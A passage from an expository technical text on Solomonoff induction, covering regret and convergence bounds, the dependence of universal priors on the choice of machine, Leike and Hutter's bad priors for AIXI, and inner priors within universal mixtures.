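Hutter also proved that no predictor does at least as well as the mixture on every source in its class and better on at least one. Such a predictor would have a lower weighted average loss over the sources, but the mixture's predictions already minimise that average. This property, called Pareto optimality, is a weak guarantee on its own because it holds for mixtures with any positive weights, including very badly chosen ones.

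### Sources that no program can compute

The convergence theorem requires a computable source, so it does not cover a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. The regret bound still applies, and it lets us compare M with Laplace's prior, which is computable and handles coins of every bias. After n flips, the expected loss of Laplace's prior exceeds that of predicting with the true bias by roughly ½ log₂ n bits. For a bias near one half, the excess is about 9 bits after a million flips and 14 after a billion. M's expected excess is at most that of Laplace's prior plus the length of a program for Laplace's prior.

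Hutter gives the general form of this argument. For any source μ and any computable mixture ξ,

Dₙ(μ, M) ≤ Dₙ(μ, ξ) + K(ξ) · ln 2 + a constant

where Dₙ is the expected total divergence over n steps. M matches the mixture up to a constant, even if neither contains the true source. If the excess loss of some computable predictor grows more slowly than the number of symbols, M's excess loss per symbol tends to zero too.

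This second bound can be useful even for a computable source. A coin whose bias is a random decimal of a thousand digits has a complexity of about 3,300 bits, and the convergence theorem allows M an excess of that size. The bound through Laplace's prior allows only ½ log₂ n bits plus the length of a short program, which is tighter for any feasible number of flips. However, this bound grows without limit because Laplace's prior keeps adding to its excess through uncertainty about the bias, whereas the convergence theorem keeps M's total excess finite.

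Matching the computable predictors does not help on some uncomputable data. One example is the sequence z from the argument that M is uncomputable. M loses at least n bits over the first n symbols of z. By the regret bound, every computable prior then loses at least n bits minus a constant, so none predicts z appreciably better than a fair coin.

### Do universal priors agree in the end?

Different universal machines give different Solomonoff priors, so the choice of machine can seem arbitrary. A common reply is that the priors' predictions will converge given enough data. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that this reply is in tension with another common one, which answers the objection that the prior is uncomputable by appealing to computable approximations. No computable prior is universal, so the convergence theorem does not cover the approximations.

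If the data come from a computable source μ, the predictions of both universal priors converge to those of μ with μ-probability 1, so they also converge to each other. The squared gap between two predictions is at most twice the sum of their squared errors. If each prior gives μ a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the expected total of the squared gaps is therefore at most about 1,390.

Any two universal priors in Levin's class dominate each other, so their total losses never differ by more than a constant on any sequence. This bound does not guarantee that their predictions converge on every sequence. Suppose one prior always gives the symbol that occurs next a probability of 1/2, while the other alternates between 3/5 and 5/12. Over two steps, each prior multiplies the probability of the data by 1/4, so their losses are equal after every second symbol, but their predictions never converge.

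The predictions of two universal priors can differ forever. Sterkenburg cites a theorem from his thesis that for each pair of Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which the two do not converge to the same predictions. No program can compute such a sequence, because on every computable sequence both predictors come to expect the correct symbol. These sequences also have a total probability of zero under each computable source. So anyone who believes that the data come from a computable source can expect the predictors to agree eventually, but this expectation depends on that belief.

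### Failure on random sequences

The exceptions include sequences that look like typical output of the source, as well as obvious anomalies such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. Per Martin-Löf gave the standard definition of a typical sequence. A sequence is random with respect to μ if it passes every effective statistical test for data from μ, including the law of large numbers. Levin found an equivalent condition, that M(x)/μ(x) stays below some constant for every initial segment x of the sequence. This means that M never beats μ by more than a fixed number of bits. The sequence z meets this condition for the fair coin, since M gives its first n symbols a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ.

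Hutter and Muchnik showed that for at least one universal M, there is a sequence α that is random with respect to the fair coin and on which M's predictions do not converge to 1/2. It had been reasonable to hope that M converges to μ on every μ-random sequence, because these sequences have total μ-probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik report that the textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi even contained a proof of this, which turned out to be wrong.

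The argument uses a semimeasure r in Levin's class whose ratio to the coin's probability keeps jumping by more than some fixed amount along α. For any universal M, the equal mixture of M and r is also universal, because it is never less than half of M. If both M and the mixture converged to 1/2 on α, the step-to-step changes in their ratios to the coin's probability would shrink to zero. Since r is twice the mixture minus M, the changes in r's ratio would also shrink to zero, which contradicts the choice of r. So at least one of the two universal priors does not converge to 1/2 on α.

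This leaves open whether a better choice of M would converge on every random sequence, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed the question as unsolved. According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2013 that convergence generally fails on some random sequences.

Hutter and Muchnik also found a prior that converges to μ on every μ-random sequence, for every computable μ. It is the mixture of all the computable priors, which Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as an alternative to M. This convergence is an advantage over M, but their bound on the mixture's total error along a single random sequence is doubly exponential in the complexity of μ. Even for a source of modest complexity, the bound is too large to guarantee anything within any amount of data that could be collected.

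## Why does the guarantee say little about finite data?

The bounds hold for data of every length, but they may permit almost any prediction on the amount of data people actually have. The constant in a bound can be larger than the data. It also depends on the universal machine, and for any prediction, we can choose a machine that leads to it. A limit on the total error also does not determine when the errors will occur.

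### When the constant is larger than the data

A fair-coin predictor, which always gives both symbols a probability of 1/2, loses n bits on n bits of data. On a deterministic source μ, a universal prior loses at most K(μ) bits, ignoring the machine's constant. If K(μ) is 1000 and we have 600 bits of data, the theorem allows a loss of 1000 bits, while the fair coin loses only 600. The bound becomes informative only once n exceeds K(μ). For shorter data, we know only that the universal prior loses at most a few bits more than the fair coin, because it dominates the fair coin too.

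The bound takes longer to rule out poor predictions when the source is noisy. For example, a source with K(μ) = 1000 might give one of the two symbols a probability of 0.6 at each step, with its program determining which one. Someone who knows μ still loses 0.971 bits per symbol on average, while predicting with a fair coin loses 1 bit, or 0.029 bits more. This excess adds up to 1000 bits after about 34,400 symbols, and until then the bound does not rule out predictions as poor as the fair coin's.

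Realistic sources may have far longer programs. If the shortest program for a source is one megabyte long, the bound is vacuous for the first 8 million bits of data. The theorems' unstated constants loosen the bound further. Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and perhaps even one of 2³⁰, but not 2⁵⁰⁰. A constant of 2³⁰ bits would make the bound vacuous for the first 134 megabytes.

### What the data have already revealed

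The bound on the total is too pessimistic if the early data reveal the source. For this case, Hutter gives a bound on the errors still to come after data x of length n:

Σ E[hₜ | x] ≤ [K(μ | x) + K(n)] · ln 2 + a constant

The sum runs over all steps after n, and hₜ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two sets of predictions at step t. K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ that can read x as an extra input. If x contains most of the information in μ, this program is short.

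In Hutter's example, each symbol is a whole image, and the source μ shows the same image forever. If the image has a complexity of about a million bits, the bound on total errors is also about a million. Once the image has appeared, a short program can recover μ from the observed data x by repeating the image, so the bound on future errors drops to a constant. Nearly all of the log loss comes from the first image, which nobody could have predicted without prior knowledge of it.

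This answers the objection only when early data reveal the rule. A source might print a billion ones, then 1000 random bits, then zeros forever. After the billion ones, K(μ | x) is still about 1000 bits, because the ones contain no information about the random string. A universal prior will have predicted the ones almost perfectly, but it can do no better than chance on most such strings. The predictor also can't check whether the data so far have revealed the rule, because working out K(μ | x) requires knowing μ.

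After a million symbols, K(n) is at most about 29 bits plus a constant, but it has no upper limit as n grows. Hutter mentions a refinement that replaces K(n) with a measure of how atypical x is as output from μ. He knew of no similar bound on future errors for priors or classes in general.

### A universal prior for every prediction

For any finite sequence x and any next bit b, some universal prior predicts b after x with near certainty. Let S be the prior that is certain the data will be x, then b, then zeros forever. The mixture 0.001·M + 0.999·S is universal because it is never less than a thousandth of M. It gives xb a probability of at least 0.999 and x a probability of at most 1, so after x it predicts b with a probability of at least 0.999. A smaller weight on M brings this probability as close to 1 as we like, and a version of S that is less certain about b gives the probabilities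 in between.

Neth describes the same problem in terms of programming languages. Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while his program for ten zeros followed by endless ones takes six. But a language could have "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic instruction, and then the second program would be shorter. Neth calls machines that use such languages "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". An object is grue if it is green and we have already observed it, or blue and we have not yet observed it. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Solomonoff's theory favours "green" only if the chosen machine can express it with a shorter program.

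A universal prior can also fail to notice an obvious pattern for a long time. Let Q be the fair coin and define

P′ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ · M + (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰) · Q

P′ dominates everything that M dominates, with constants 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. Suppose the data are all 1s, and M gives a long run of 1s a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰. Each additional 1 halves the probability that Q gives to the data, while M's probability hardly changes. M's weight relative to Q therefore roughly doubles with each symbol, but it starts so small that it takes about 1010 symbols to equal Q's.

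| Ones seen so far | Posterior weight of M | Probability that P′ gives to another one | Total log loss of P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 2⁻⁵¹⁰ | 0.5000 | 500 bits |
| 1000 | 1/1025 | 0.5005 | 1000 bits |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1009 bits |
| 1020 | 1024/1025 | 0.9995 | 1010 bits |

After 1000 ones in a row, P′ still assigns probability 1/2 to another one. After twenty more ones, it assigns a probability close to 1. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows P′ to lose about 1010 bits on this sequence.

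P′ is also the random-program prior of a different universal machine. This machine reads its input until it finds a one or has read 1000 zeros. If it finds a one, it copies the rest of the input to the output. If it reads 1000 zeros, it runs the rest as a program on the ordinary universal machine. A random input begins with 1000 zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the output probabilities are exactly those of P′. On this machine, every program that does more than copy its input is over 1000 bits long.

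The average losses per symbol of two fixed machines converge as the data grow. But Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the data first and then choose the machines, the ratio between their probabilities for the data can be anything. People who ask which prior to trust for a particular data set are in this situation, because they already have the data.

### When actions decide what gets observed

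P′ recovers because it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent that acts on its predictions may never see the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter studied this problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). AIXI has a universal prior over all the computable environments it might be in and chooses actions to maximise its expected future reward. Changing the machine alters the bound on Solomonoff prediction only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that no comparable result is possible for AIXI.

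Their first example is an agent that has two actions and counts reward only from its first m steps. The machine reads m extra input bits, one per step, and each bit determines whether it swaps the agent's two actions before passing the agent's choice to the environment. All 2ᵐ patterns of swaps are equally likely. Averaged over them, the reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, so every way of acting is optimal under this prior.

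Their "dogmatic prior" makes the agent follow a particular policy, meaning a rule that specifies an action after every history. The policy can be any computable one. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, ν gives it zero reward forever. The new prior is

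ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number and rewards lie between 0 and 1. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so the observations never change their relative weights. The posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, this is about 99%, so departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 0.0099. The agent therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01.

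In a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, for instance, the prescribed policy might get only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would follow that policy and score 1/3 on average, while random guessing would score 1/2. AIXI would learn how well its own policy performs but would never learn that other policies do better. This failure depends on the agent planning ahead, because an AIXI that considers only the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction.

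Leike and Hutter trace the failures to a lack of exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploratory actions, and its average performance converges to the optimum whichever universal machine it uses. But to explore, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Without such exploration, more data may not correct an agent's prior, though it would correct a passive predictor's.

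### Can we rule out the bad machines?

Most people would reject the machine behind P′ as contrived. To turn this reaction into a rule, we can require short translators, which are programs that make one machine imitate another. If a translator of 100 bits lets a new machine imitate a trusted one, the total loss of the new machine's prior exceeds the trusted prior's by at most 100 bits on any data. (Since a translator is itself a program, one machine's whole prior sits inside the other's.)

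The requirement has to apply in the right direction. An ordinary machine can imitate the machine behind P′ with a short program, because the rule about the 1000 zeros is easy to state, but the machine behind P′ needs 1000 bits to imitate the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculated translator lengths for their own examples. For the prior that makes all actions equal, the bad machine can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of m bits, where m is the length of the agent's lifetime.

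For the dogmatic prior, the translator in one direction takes at most −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is only 7 bits when ε = 0.01. The translator in the opposite direction is also fairly short if the policy has a short program, so requiring short translators in both directions may not exclude this prior. A difference of a few bits hardly matters to a passive predictor, which loses them only once, but it can determine everything an agent does. Appealing to natural machines is therefore a much stronger reply for prediction than for action.

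Even for prediction, the guarantee leaves open which machine we should trust. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to answer this without choosing a starting point. Müller defined a random walk in which each step goes from one machine to another that it imitates, and steps that need shorter translators are more likely. He looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the machines that another step of the walk would leave unchanged. The machines with the highest probabilities could have counted as the natural ones, but no stationary distribution exists.

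### Adding everything we already know

Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translator, but he replies that we almost never start from nothing. We can put our background knowledge y, ideally all of science, before the new data x and predict from the long sequence yx. Or we can keep x separate and weight each source ν by 2^(−K(ν | y)), which gives more weight to sources that have a short description given y. A program can ignore y, so K(μ | y) is at most K(μ) plus a constant. Using y can therefore loosen the bound by at most that constant, and it may tighten the bound greatly.

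This solves the problem with P′. Suppose y is a million-bit text that some 300,000-bit program prints. M gives y a probability of at least about 2^(−300,000), compared with 2^(−1,000,000) for the fair coin. M's initial handicap of 1000 bits no longer matters, and P′ predicts the next symbol just as M does.

But we can construct another prior whose weights the text does not change. Let Q* agree with M about the first million symbols and treat every later symbol as a fair coin flip. Mixing M and Q* with the same weights as before, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, gives a universal prior. M and Q* assign y the same probability, so their weights are the same after the text as before it. If a run of ones follows, the prior will again give each of about the first thousand a probability near 1/2.

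Q* changes its behaviour at an arbitrary date, just as "grue" does. No amount of background knowledge can exclude every prior of this kind, because we can always set the date just after the knowledge ends. Hutter makes the more modest claim that a long background makes predictions less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines. This seems right, but while background knowledge makes a reasonable starting point more useful, it can't provide one.

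### No promise about the next symbol

Even with a fixed machine and plenty of data, a bound on the total error doesn't limit the error at the next step. For example, the source that prints a billion ones before its random string has a complexity of little more than 1000 bits. The theorem therefore limits the predictor to about that many wrong guesses, but nearly all of them can come after a billion correct ones.

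For coin flips and other independent trials, Hutter reports a bound on the individual step. If the coin's bias is θ, the expected squared Hellinger distance at step n is at most a constant times K(θ) · ln 2 / n. With K(θ) = 1000, the bound after a million flips is 0.0007 times the constant. But few series are like independent coin flips. Hutter notes that ornithologists don't sample ravens at random, and he calls it "more than questionable" to treat sunrises as independent trials.

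For computable sources in general, he found essentially only one bound on a single step, and he calls it weak. It applies to the probability that M gives to the wrong symbol at step n of a binary sequence:

2^(−K(n)) ≤ M(wrong symbol) ≤ 2^(2Km(x) − K(n))

Both inequalities hold up to constant factors. Km(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the first n symbols of the data, possibly followed by more. The upper limit is below 1 only if K(n) is more than twice Km(x). If Km(x) is 1000 bits, K(n) must exceed 2000 bits, which, ignoring the constants, requires n to be at least about 2¹⁹⁷⁸. The upper limit is therefore useful only for very simple sequences.

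### Doubt at simple numbers

The simplest case is a sequence of ones, for which Km stays below a small constant. The two limits then agree up to a constant factor, and the probability that a zero follows n ones is

M(0 | n ones) ≈ 2^(−K(n))

The lower limit follows from a small change to the earlier proof that M loses some probability at every step. That proof used a short program that runs the rest of its input until n symbols have appeared and then stops. Here, the program prints a zero before it stops.

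The upper limit comes from the sequences 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. None is the beginning of another, so the probabilities M gives them sum to at most 1. A program can approach these probabilities from below, so they are a possible set of weights for the numbers n. As with the weights for sources, no such set can exceed 2^(−K(n)) by more than a constant factor, so M gives n ones followed by a zero a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Dividing this by the probability of n ones gives the probability of a zero after n ones. The probability of n ones never falls below some positive value, so the division changes only the constant.

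The probability of a zero thus depends on how briefly n can be described. The number 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, has a short description because a program can store the number 20 and raise 2 to that power. By the bound on K for whole numbers, this takes about 9 bits plus a constant. Most numbers of that size have a complexity of at least 20 bits, and none has more than about 29 bits plus a constant. If the constants are similar, M makes a zero roughly 2,000 to a million times as probable after 2²⁰ ones as after a typical run of about the same length. Laplace's prior gives a zero almost the same probability, about one in a million, in both cases.

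Hutter applies this to sunrises. After 2²⁰ days, or about 2,871 years, M gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise than it does on an ordinary day around that time. Hutter finds this odd but not completely absurd, since people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two, and some flowers have a Fibonacci number of petals. He adds that we rarely know exactly when a sequence began. If we average over the possible starting points, these spikes in probability largely disappear.

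The spikes can't be too frequent, because the weights 2^(−K(n)) sum to at most 1. For example, at most 1024 numbers have a complexity of 10 bits or less. But some enormous numbers, such as 2^(2^20), have short descriptions, so a spike can come extremely late.

No program can compute, for every chosen height, how long it takes until the spikes stay below it. Suppose a program could take any m and return a number N such that every n from N onwards has a complexity above m bits. We could then describe N by giving this program m, which takes far fewer than m bits when m is large. But N was supposed to have a complexity above m bits, so no such program exists. So even on the simplest sequence, there is no computable limit on how long M's predictions take to converge.

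### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction appeal to convergence to answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine, and to computable approximations to answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable. Neth accepts both replies for the sake of argument but denies that they can be combined.

An approximation that people can use must be computable. Neth also wants its probabilities to sum to 1, since someone whose probabilities don't may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. By Putnam's argument, any such prior p gives probability zero to some computable sequence D. A second approximation p′ gives probability zero to a possibly different sequence D′. But p could give D′ a positive probability, and p′ could do the same for D.

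Two simple priors illustrate what happens then: the fair coin, and an equal mixture of the fair coin and the rule "always 0". The coin gives an endless run of zeros probability zero, while the mixture gives it 1/2. If the data are all zeros, the mixture's probability that only zeros will follow soon approaches 1, while the coin's stays at zero. The same data have therefore increased the difference between the two priors' probabilities from 1/2 to nearly 1, the maximum.

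Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 the general result that whenever p gives a positive probability to something p′ rules out, p also gives a positive probability to their ending up in maximal disagreement. Convergence therefore can't justify an arbitrary choice between p and p′. People face this choice even if they agree on a natural machine, because they may approximate its prior in different ways.

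We could accept only approximations that rule out exactly the same things. They would then converge, but they would all give probability zero to some computable sequences. That is a substantive assumption about the world, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to assume only computability.

A referee suggested another way out, in which a person's real probabilities could be those of M and the approximations would only be tools for calculating them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could adopt an uncomputable prior. He doubts that a physical agent can, because such an agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. This depends on what it takes to have a prior, which he leaves open.

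The dilemma concerns the limit of infinite data, so it is less of a setback than it seems for someone with limited data. Convergence never guaranteed that two universal priors would agree on a particular finite data set. Computable predictors can still have useful regret bounds. For example, the total log loss of an equal mixture of a million computable predictors is at most 20 bits more than that of the best one, on any data. But somebody has to choose the million predictors, and that choice is open to the same objection as the choice of machine.

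### Any computable predictor is an approximation of something

The advice to approximate M may not narrow down the choice of predictor. The usual approximation limits the number of computation steps and anything else in the definition that could grow without bound. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as such an approximation for some choice of universal machine and limits. We only have to design the machine so that it can imitate nothing else within those limits.

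Laplace's prior and the fair coin would both count. Sterkenburg concludes that describing progress in machine learning as movement towards Solomonoff's ideal is empty, since we could describe any other set of methods in the same way. His point is weaker if we choose the machine before looking at the predictors. But then we need a reason to choose that machine, and the universality of its prior isn't one, because every universal machine has a universal prior.

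Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for induction, but Sterkenburg thinks that its advice to people who design predictors amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Its supporters would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight. He replies that every computable predictor favours sequences that are simple by some measure, so this advice is empty too unless we say which measures are legitimate. Nor can we use the advice to work out which of two approximations will do better in the short term. For that we would need assumptions that favour some patterns over others, and Sterkenburg thinks that designers would do better to examine such assumptions directly.

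## How can a universal prior contain other priors?

Any prior can be a component of a mixture, including a prior that is itself a mixture and learns from data. Suppose we give the fair coin a weight of 0.99 and Laplace's prior, which treats all biases as equally likely at the start, a weight of 0.01. After ten ones, the coin contributes 0.99/1024, or 0.000967, to the probability the mixture assigns the data. Laplace's prior contributes 0.01/11, or 0.000909, so it has about 48% of the posterior weight. After twenty ones, it has about 99.8%.

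| Ones seen so far | Posterior weight of Laplace's prior | Probability that Laplace's prior gives to another one | Probability that the mixture gives to another one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.857 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.917 | 0.702 |
| 15 | 95% | 0.941 | 0.921 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.955 | 0.954 |

Learning happens at two levels here. As ones come in, the mixture shifts weight from the fair coin to Laplace's prior, while Laplace's prior shifts its own weight toward coins that favour ones. Laplace's prior initially gives a tenth of its weight to coins with more than a 90% chance of producing a one. These coins therefore start with 0.1% of the mixture's total weight, even though they are not a separate component of it. Their share rises to 33% after ten ones in a row and 89% after twenty.

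We call a component an inner prior if it spreads probability over many hypotheses and learns from data, and we call the prior that contains it the outer prior. Starting with the outer prior instead of the better inner one adds only a limited loss. In this example, the extra loss is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, and the outer prior has incurred nearly all of it after twenty ones.

### Interpreters as inner priors

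The priors inside M come from programs. In the algebra of Wood and colleagues, each input begins with a codeword that selects a machine, and some of these machines are themselves universal. The codeword for a universal machine is an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in another language. The coin flips that follow it on the tape form a random program in that language, so the output follows the selected machine's Solomonoff prior. A 300-bit interpreter gives that prior a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰ in M.

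The prior P′, which was slow to predict more ones after a run of ones, also has this structure, with M as an inner prior of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller describes how reading part of an input turns one computer into another. A computer C emulates a computer D through a string x if C, given x followed by any string s, does what D would do given s alone. Müller notes that after a universal computer reads one bit, at least one of the two computers it can become is still universal. To see why, let V be another universal computer. The first computer emulates V through some string, which begins with a 0 or a 1. After reading that bit, the computer can still emulate V through the rest of the string, and through V it can emulate every other computer.

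The same argument works for the machines that define M. Each value of the first bit has probability 1/2, so at least half of every Solomonoff prior consists of another universal prior, even if the machine is well designed.

Two universal priors can also contain each other with very unequal weights. Müller starts with an ordinary universal computer and a string s of a million random bits. He then defines a second computer that prints s if its input is 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and runs the rest of its input on the ordinary computer. The second computer's prior contains the ordinary one's with a weight of 1/2. The ordinary prior contains the second one with a weight of only about 2^(−1,000,000), because a program that simulates the second computer has to include s. The second computer prints s with a probability of more than 1/2, while the ordinary one prints it with a probability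 of about 2^(−1,000,000). The second computer's probability of printing any other string comes entirely from the ordinary prior it contains.

### Direct and indirect routes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished two ways a belief can appear in a universal prior. Let μ be the predictor that corresponds to the belief. The universal prior can contain μ directly, as a simple component with weight w_μ. It can also contain μ indirectly, through an inner prior Q. If the universal prior gives Q the weight w_Q, and Q gives μ the weight v_μ, then the belief's weight through Q is w_Q·v_μ.

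Christiano's example is a wasteful programming language in which a program does nothing interesting unless each of its characters appears ten times in a row. The language is still universal, since we can write any program in it at ten times the usual length. But a program that is already running can read the rest of its input without the repetition. We can therefore start with an interpreter for a better language, written with each character repeated ten times, and follow it with ordinary code in that language.

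Suppose the data need a program of L bits in the better language, and the interpreter would be k bits long without the repetition. The direct route takes 10L bits. The indirect route takes 10k bits for the interpreter plus L bits for the program, so it is shorter when L is greater than 10k/9, which is about 333 bits for k = 300.

| Program length in the better language (L) | Direct route | Indirect route | Shorter route |
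|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 3,100 bits | direct, by 2,100 bits |
| 333 bits | 3,330 bits | 3,333 bits | direct, by 3 bits |
| 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 4,000 bits | indirect, by 6,000 bits |
| 10,000 bits | 100,000 bits | 13,000 bits | indirect, by 87,000 bits |

At L = 1000, the input that goes through the interpreter has 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the direct program.

The interpreter is also the reason such a bad language can satisfy the guarantee. With direct programs alone, the wasteful language would be 9L bits behind the better one, and L has no upper limit, but the interpreter keeps the gap to at most 3000 bits.

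Few languages waste nine characters out of ten. Suppose the outer language needs r bits for every bit of the better language, and the interpreter takes I bits to write in the outer language. The indirect route is then shorter when (r − 1)·L is greater than I. If the outer language needs only 1% more bits, a 3000-bit interpreter makes the indirect route shorter when L exceeds 300,000. If the outer language already suits the data as well as any other, no interpreter makes the indirect route shorter. Christiano's example therefore proves that the indirect route can be much shorter, but not how often it is. That depends on how much a better language would shorten the description of the data in question.

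### A less artificial case

Inner priors are common in ordinary statistics. Hutter points out that M also dominates computable mixtures over continuous parameters. These mixtures include many priors that statisticians have derived from principles such as symmetry.

The program for the earlier coin with a random thousand-digit bias takes about 3,300 bits. If the bias is near one half and a program for Laplace's prior takes 100 bits, Laplace's prior needs about 9 more bits than the exact coin to encode a million flips. Counting both the program and the encoded flips, its total is still about 3,190 bits shorter. The difference shrinks with more flips, but it would take some 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ flips to reach zero.

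In this example, a coin with its bias rounded to three digits is a serious rival to Laplace's prior. Its program is also short, and over a million flips the rounding loses less than one bit. With much more data, the rounding would matter and a coin with more digits would predict better, whereas Laplace's prior refines its estimate of the bias within a single program.

If the coin's bias is an uncomputable number, M contains no model with exactly that bias. It can predict the flips only through an inner prior such as Laplace's or through increasingly accurate approximations of the bias.

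### Derivation: data never change the balance between two routes

Suppose that μ has both routes into the outer prior P. Its direct posterior weight after the data x is w_μ·μ(x)/P(x). To find the posterior weight of the indirect route, multiply the weight of Q in P by the weight of μ in Q:

[w_Q · Q(x) / P(x)] · [v_μ · μ(x) / Q(x)] = w_Q · v_μ · μ(x) / P(x)

Q(x) cancels. The ratio between the direct and the indirect weight is therefore

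w_μ : w_Q · v_μ

and the data don't appear in it. Both routes lead to the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. In the wasteful language at L = 1000, the indirect route has its advantage of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ before any data arrive and keeps exactly that advantage afterwards. The same is true of two different predictors for as long as they give the data equal probabilities.

The weight of the inner prior as a whole can change. Suppose w_Q is 2⁻¹⁰, v_μ is 2⁻²⁰ and the direct weight w_μ is 2⁻²⁵. At the start, Q has 2¹⁵ times the direct weight of μ. If the data follow μ and the other hypotheses in Q fail, Q loses nearly all the probability it had given them. It can end up with only 1/32 of the direct weight, since w_Q·v_μ is 2⁻³⁰. The ratio can't fall below 1/32, because Q(x) is always at least v_μ·μ(x).

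An inner prior may therefore lead early because it is broad, and the direct route may still overtake it later. In the extreme case of the thousand-digit coin, the direct route must eventually overtake Laplace's prior, because that prior spreads its weight over a continuum of biases and gives no single bias a positive weight.

### Derivation: data never rule out a universal inner prior

Suppose now that the outer prior P belongs to Levin's class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and that the inner prior Q is universal for that class. Q then dominates P, so there is a constant c above zero such that Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every x. The posterior weight of Q is

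w_Q · Q(x) / P(x) ≥ w_Q · c

This lower limit holds for every sequence to which P gives a positive probability, however long it is.

Inner priors that are not universal lack this protection. If the data alternate 010101…, the weight of Laplace's prior in the opening example drops from 1% to about 0.27% after twenty symbols and 0.0013% after a million. It tends to zero because the fair coin predicts this pattern slightly better than Laplace's prior.

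The protected weight may be tiny. The interpreter in the wasteful language gives the better language's prior a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰. If the better language can imitate the wasteful one with a 200-bit translator, c is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the lower limit is 2⁻³²⁰⁰, which is too small to affect predictions in practice. But we can't tell which of two universal inner priors is right, even from infinite data. Each dominates the other, so the ratio of their posterior weights always stays between two fixed positive numbers.

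The outer prior has to belong to the class that Q dominates, and the equal mixture of M and the uncomputable sequence z is outside that class. If the data follow z, the posterior weight of M after n symbols is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it tends to zero even though M is universal for Levin's class.

### Derivation: the shortest description already includes the indirect routes

Hutter's inequality for alternative sets of weights also applies to the weights v inside an inner prior, provided that a program can approximate them from below:

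K(μ) ≤ K(v) + log₂(1/v_μ) + a constant

The right side is now the number of bits needed to describe μ indirectly. It takes K(v) bits to specify the inner prior by its weights, and another log₂(1/v_μ) bits to pick out μ within it.

If "direct weight" means 2^(−K(μ)), the weight μ gets indirectly through v can exceed it by at most a constant factor. In the wasteful language, a belief with L = 1000 has a complexity of about 4,000 bits, because its shortest program begins with the interpreter. The 10,000-bit program is longer, so it doesn't affect K. The useful question is therefore which kind of program is shortest.

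A universal inner prior also gives a bound in the other direction. If a translator of t bits lets the inner language run programs written in the outer one, every outer program has an inner counterpart that is t bits longer. Describing μ through the interpreter then takes at most K(μ) bits plus the lengths of the interpreter and the translator. With the numbers above, this indirect description is at most 3,200 bits longer than the shortest one, even for a belief that takes a billion bits to describe.

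A belief may also gain weight from having many descriptions, which K doesn't count. For example, 2¹⁰⁰ different programs of 1000 bits have the same total weight as one program of 900 bits. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* studies this total, which is the probability that a random input begins with any of the codes for a given semimeasure. For finite strings, the coding theorem says that a string with a large total always has a correspondingly short program, up to a constant. The proof depends on noticing when two programs have printed the same string. No general method can tell whether two programs define the same semimeasure, so Lang thinks the theorem probably fails for semimeasures.

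If he is right, a predictor could get much more weight from many long programs than its shortest description suggests. The total would also depend heavily on the choice of universal machine. Lang credits Cole Wyeth with an argument that changing the machine can alter the total by more than any constant factor. Summing over all of a predictor's programs is therefore a less stable measure of its weight than using only the shortest.

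### A prior that contains itself

M is one of its own inner priors, because the mixture includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure and M is one of these. In terms of programs, one codeword selects the universal machine itself, and the rest of the input is a random program for that machine.

If a universal prior M contains a copy of itself, the copy has no effect on M's predictions. Let w be the copy's weight in M. After any data x, its posterior weight is w·M(x)/M(x), which is still w. The other components together contribute (1 − w)·M(x), so removing the copy and dividing the remaining weights by 1 − w gives M again. The copy contains another copy, which has weight w² in the outer prior, and so on, but they all make the same predictions as M.

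For prediction, self-membership is "not by itself an important property", according to *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003).

A mixture of all the computable priors can't contain itself, because its components are computable and a prior that dominates them all can't be.

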